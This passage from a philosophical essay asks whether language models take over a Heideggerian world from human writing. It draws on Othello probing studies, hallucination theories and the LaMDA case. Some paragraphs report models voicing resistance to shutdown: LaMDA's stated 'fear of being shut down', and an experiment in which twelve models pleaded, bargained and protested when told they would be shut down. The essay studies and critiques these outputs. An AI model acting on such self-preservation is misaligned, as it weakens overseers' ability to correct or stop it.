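In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) develops this reply by comparing model training with apprenticeship. An apprentice watches a master, tries for herself and gets corrected until she can do the work without being able to say how. Training corrects a model's predictions in much the same way. Cheng's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. He couldn't write his skill down as a list of rules, because the best angle for his knife depends on the gap between the bones,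 which depends on how deep he has already cut, and so on.

Cheng's comparison does show that a skill is no less a skill for being learned. But Cook Ding also gets corrections from cutting the ox. If he cuts badly, the blade hits bone and he has to sharpen it. A language model learning from text gets its corrections from what people wrote. Robots that learn from recordings of human operators are in a similar position because, as Hoffmann and Patni point out, they can't choose actions during that training and see the results. This affects where the standard of success comes from, the third of the five differences.

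In nearly all these tests, researchers score the system against their own answer key. To see whether a system had a standard of its own, they could let a robot try cutting the cucumber with the ruler, without telling it what a good cube looks like, and watch whether it treated a squashed cube as a failure. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the robot might have learned from recipes that people want neat cubes. A robot that picks up a dropped object again shows that it is tracking a goal, but one that somebody else gave it.

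None of the tests gives direct evidence of whether the system cares about anything. Glenberg and Robertson suggest that one reason people rated the unusual uses lower than the ordinary ones is that a light sleeper might expect the crackling leaves to keep her awake. A language model doesn't have to sleep on the leaves, but it could give the same reason because people have written about noisy beds.

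## Whether language models take over a world from human writing

People write about what their tools are for, which things belong together, and what to do when something breaks. A language model that learns from this writing might pick up much of what Heidegger calls significance without ever having used a tool. Heidegger's own account gives this idea some support, because he thinks people also get most of their understanding of the world from others.

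### What one does and what one says

A child learns that one eats soup with a spoon and knocks before entering a bedroom, usually long before she could say why. Heidegger calls the source of such norms *das Man*, after the German pronoun in sentences like "one doesn't do that". The usual translation is "the they", as in "that's what they say", though Dreyfus preferred "the one". Everyone belongs to the they by doing and saying what people generally do and say, and it is not any particular person or group. An essay in Commonweal describes it as an everyday background that we all depend on to make ourselves understood.

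In section 27 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger says that the "they" (*das Man*) lays out the relations that make up significance. A hammer is for driving nails because that is what one does with hammers, and it stays a hammer even if a carpenter props a door open with it. Roles such as carpenter or parent are public in the same way. Someone can later make a role her own, which Heidegger calls authenticity, but she has to start from the public version. He didn't mean this as a moral criticism. Law & Liberty's *ChatGPT and the Promise of Authenticity* uses the example of a lawyer who overbills his clients because "that's just what one does".

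The they also has a way of talking, which Heidegger calls *idle talk*. People repeat what they have heard about something they haven't dealt with themselves, and the repetition makes it sound well founded. He says the same happens in writing when authors rely on what they have skimmed. This describes much of what language models write, but Heidegger was describing people who also cook, work and worry.

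### The argument that language carries a world

The argument for language models runs as follows:

1. The relations that make up significance are public, and nobody has a private set of them.
2. Newcomers take these relations over from other people, largely through what other people say.
3. Writing records an enormous amount of what people say.
4. The relations affect which words come next, so a network that learns to predict writing has to learn them.
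5. A network can therefore take over significance without having a body.

The sociologist Harry Collins provided some evidence for step 2. He had spent decades talking to physicists who search for gravitational waves, but had never done their work. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell which of them was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins. He argued against Dreyfus that a person can become fluent in the language of a practice by talking to people who practise it. But Collins already had a body and a working life. His case shows that language can bring one more practice to someone who already has a world, which isn't enough to establish step 5.

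Millerman School's *Being-in-the-World-Model* makes the boldest claim for language models. It argues that they are closer to a world, in Heidegger's sense, than *world models*, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change, even if language models mostly produce idle talk. Many AI researchers, among them Yann LeCun, think that the future belongs to world models and that language models are a dead end. The essay replies that a system that predicts how a ball will bounce models one of the things inside a world, while language lets things make sense together in the first place. It relies here on Heidegger's description of language as "the house of Being".

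That phrase comes from a text of the 1940s, though. Heidegger had earlier held, in section 18 of *Being and Time*, that people first understand things through their involvements, and that words grow out of this understanding. On that view, a system that had only the words would lack the understanding they come from. Heidegger later changed his mind and wrote "untrue" beside the passage in his own copy. So a defender of language models can appeal to his later view, but can't combine it with the account of hammers without explaining how the two fit together.

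Heidegger's later work doesn't reliably support this view either. Repin, in *Large language models and M. Heidegger's philosophy of language*, starts from the same phrase about the house of Being and concludes that language models turn language into a stock of statistics to draw on. Writers also disagree about how Heidegger's earlier terms apply. *Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (2024) finds parallels to both the ready-to-hand and the present-at-hand in the statistics of words, whereas Shakeri finds only the present-at-hand. Since the same mechanism can be read in all these ways, its resemblance to Heidegger's concepts is by itself weak evidence for any one reading.

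The Millerman School essay also notes that models reason differently when a prompt expresses stress or urgency. It asks whether this might be something like a mood, which Heidegger considers part of all understanding. A simpler explanation is that people write differently in an emergency and models have learned to do the same. The essay doesn't answer the question, and a change in wording would not be enough to settle it.

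### Where the sense of a text comes from

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs give the most careful argument on the other side. They begin with an answer that GPT-3 generated to a survey about the pandemic. The answer describes feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus, and it is easy to identify with.

They don't argue that a computer can't produce meaning because it handles only the form of language. If it handled only form, they say, it would be very surprising that models produce text with new and relevant meaning. They also accept that models often seem to know, in a practical sense, which facts are relevant, so Dreyfus's arguments need more than an update.

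They attribute this success to patterns in human language. They compare a language to a glove that many hands have shaped over time and that now guides each new hand. Speakers and writers also combine ready-made pieces, such as stock phrases and familiar ways of telling a story. A model extracts these patterns from text and recombines them. Readers can make sense of the result because it follows the patterns they use to make sense of their own lives, but there is no speaker behind it, as if the glove had no hand in it.

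Durt and colleagues discuss LaMDA, a Google model that said it had "a very deep fear of being shut down". A Google engineer concluded that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues point out that a computer that fears being shut down is a cliché, best known from the film *2001*, and that confessional phrases such as "I've never said this out loud before" are just as common. People often miss such clichés because much of their own speech is only what "one" says. Heidegger's concept of "the they" therefore explains both why models sound human and why sounding human is poor evidence of sentience.

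This is a good reply to anyone who infers feelings from LaMDA's words. It is a less complete account of what models can do, because a model could reproduce "patterns of language use" either by storing phrases or by building a representation of whatever produced the patterns. Durt and colleagues accept that text reflects part of how people use language in the world, and the dispute is over how much a network can recover from that part.

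Krämer, in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, also holds that readers supply what is missing, restoring the depth of a flat text by interpreting it. *Does Writing have a Future?* objects that critics of language models often assume an old picture of authors, truth and meaning. A more practical difficulty is that some text now has no human reader. A software agent might write itself a note that the supplier closes at noon, and an hour later move a delivery forward because of the note. People gave the words their meaning, but no human reader's interpretation explains why the agent changed the delivery.

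### Whether missing time, mood and care explain fabrication

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that language models *hallucinate*, or produce fluent text that is false or unsupported, because they lack a world. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that attention produces a web of relations among words that resembles Heidegger's web of references, but they call this web "flat" because its words refer only to other words. For people, time, mood and care rule out some ways of continuing. Nothing in a flat web rules them out, and the model has to continue the text anyway, so on their account some hallucination is unavoidable.

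In their example, a user asks how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle. Both names often occur near discussions of planets and philosophy, so a model may write a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle lived about 1,900 years earlier. They admit that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to "scaffolding" such as further training and search tools, which they think hides the flatness without removing it.

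Ackermann and Emanuilov's first evidence is a set of seven prompts to GPT-4, each matched to one of Heidegger's concepts and printed with one output. Some of the outputs are plain errors, such as putting the flashlight on the shelf when the prompt had placed it in the drawer and the batteries on the shelf. But others aren't errors. When a prompt described a woman sitting alone in the dark listening to the rain, the model wrote that she wondered whether she had paid the gas bill and decided to watch a comedy special. Ackermann and Emanuilov count this as a failure of mood, but it is an ordinary thing for a sad person to do.

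Seven chosen outputs can't show that errors cluster where time, mood or care matter. To show that, the researchers would need to count errors on many prompts of each kind and on equally difficult prompts that don't depend on these things. They propose benchmarks of this sort but leave them for later work. They also explain correct answers as traces of human understanding in the training text. If errors confirm the theory and correct answers never count against it, only comparing error rates could test it.

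Their second piece of evidence is an experiment on twelve models, each told that it was about to be shut down. In one version, this message followed a made-up history of reasoning, and in another, it followed a reminder that the model had no self or goals. Each model had ten trials per version, and a program scored the answers for pleading, bargaining and protest. The made-up history increased such language in ten models, by as much as 0.60 on their measure, and the reminder reduced it in most.

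Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that models only recombine what people have written about survival. That may well be true, but the experiment doesn't show it, because a system that did care about surviving might also say more about it when given more context. The longer prompt also differed in content, so we can't tell whether length or content mattered without testing a history of the same length about something else. And the theory was supposed to explain why models invent facts about Marie Curie, which is a different problem from pleading for survival.

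In 2025, researchers at OpenAI offered a simpler explanation of invented facts. They argued that models guess because training and tests reward a lucky guess more than an honest "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov say that the architecture gives a model no way to decline. A model does have to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know", and developers can train it to write this more often. People who have moods and cares also invent facts. For example, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, sincerely describe events that never happened.

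In *The extimate core of understanding*, Heimann and Hübener compare language models with psychosis as the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan described it, and argue that models "cheat on negations". They say that a model has, at bottom, only the probability that one word follows another, which is always a positive relation. Human thought, they argue, also has several kinds of negation, which they connect with what Heidegger wrote about nothingness. Researchers can look inside a network to check whether it has only such relations between words.

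### How a probe reads a board from a network

The clearest tests use networks given only moves from a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares other than the one it names.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", and had to predict the next square. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised whole games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all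 possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network with a *probe*, which works like this:

1. Run the network on part of a game and record the 512 numbers that one of its layers produces at the latest move.
2. Work out the real board from the moves with an ordinary program.
3. Train a small separate program, the probe, to tell from the 512 numbers whether a given square is empty, black or white.
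4. Test the probe on positions that it hasn't seen.

The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board state by itself. But the probe had to be a small neural network to succeed. A simpler *linear* probe, which adds up the 512 numbers with fixed weights, got at least 20% wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain this result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's colour. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights cannot read off the colour. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose above 99%.

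A probe could find information that the network never uses, so both teams also changed the board position encoded in the network. Suppose a white disc lies between a black disc and an empty square, so that black can play on the empty square. If the researchers push the network's internal numbers towards "mine" for the white disc, black has nothing left to trap there, and the network should stop predicting that move. Nanda and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.1. Such changes worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which memorised games can't explain.

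These results count against the idea that a network trained on sequences has only relations between one item and the next. The network represents a board that wasn't among the words it was trained on, and it keeps track of time at least to the extent of whose turn it is. It also has a simple form of negation, since Nanda and colleagues found that it represents "empty" as almost the opposite of "someone has played here". Heidegger and Lacan meant much more than this by negation, but it is still more than a probability that one move follows another.

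### One coherent picture or many separate rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had the whole board right, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

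In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network handles a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network a little further on a small sample of labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If the network organises games by their boards, it should give two such games the same label, and it should usually distinguish between games that lead to different boards.

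Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen Othello before the new task scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the scores were 0.62 and 0.84, so the earlier training had made the network worse. The other four types of network they tested did improve on the first measure. They found that networks tend to merge boards that allow the same legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it drew still allowed the right set of legal moves, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

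In one way, Heidegger would expect this of a user, since a carpenter can know what her hammer lets her do without knowing what it weighs. So an incomplete record of the board doesn't show that the network lacks an understanding of the game. The incomplete record becomes a weakness when the task changes, for example to saying which player has more discs. Squares that didn't affect the legal moves then matter, and networks that did worse on the two measures also tended to do worse on questions like this.

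Vafa and colleagues found a more striking failure in a transformer trained on 10 million simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The transformer's predictions fitted a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

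*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn from scratch which symbols were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous positions instead, and added some noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, a network given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler had done, while one given only the most recent positions represented forces, as Newton had. The failure was therefore specific to one design. But the researchers knew Newton's law and chose changes that suit it, and nobody has a similar list of changes for learning what birthday parties are like.

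Othello networks also depend on the games they are trained on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that a network trained on random games gave illegal moves little probability, rising to about 7% near the end of a game. They could also tell from its internal numbers whether a move broke the rules, and which rule. But they cite an earlier finding by Vafa that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If a few of its moves are swapped for other legal ones, most of its games go wrong. Human writing is more like the championship games, because people write about what they choose to do and leave out most of what they could have done.

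People's knowledge is patchy too. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube, and many drew it continuing to curve. Those students could catch balls and had a world in Heidegger's sense, so a patchwork of rules about physics is not evidence that a system lacks one.

### A world model and a world

A world model represents the state of something and predicts what it will do next, whereas a world, for Heidegger, is where things matter to someone. Some philosophers think a world model is enough for understanding, or at least a sign of it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains understanding in terms of an internal model of a target system and applies this account to Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an imaginary listener who hears only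 the moves of a game you are playing and begins to call out legal ones. You then find that it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board, and you naturally conclude that it has been following the game.

A good world model would be evidence for part of what Heidegger describes. Someone whose drill fails halfway through a job needs to know how a change in one place affects the rest. Language models can already predict some effects of this kind in words. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called WebDreamer that writes out what a web page would show after each possible click before choosing one. The survey also notes that errors build up when such predictions run many steps ahead. If a system could keep its predictions accurate through a long and unfamiliar job, it would be hard to argue that it had only isolated facts about its tools.

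A world model doesn't supply the purpose of an activity, however. Serious Othello players want the corners because opponents can't flip a disc there. The network trained on random games learned the board and the rules, but nothing in its training made a corner better than any other legal move, since none of those games was an attempt to win.

The network trained on championship games is closer to a language model. It should favour corners, because the players in its training games took them in order to win. What mattered to those players has shaped its predictions, and in that sense it has taken something over from them. We could find out how much by changing the rules so that the player with *fewer* discs wins. Corners then become bad moves, and a human player who is told the new rule starts to avoid them. The championship network can't be told the rule, but a language model can be given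 it in a prompt. If the model then also valued the edges and the early moves differently, without having seen games of this kind, it would have learned how the value of a move depends on the aim of the game, although the aim would still come from whoever wrote the prompt.
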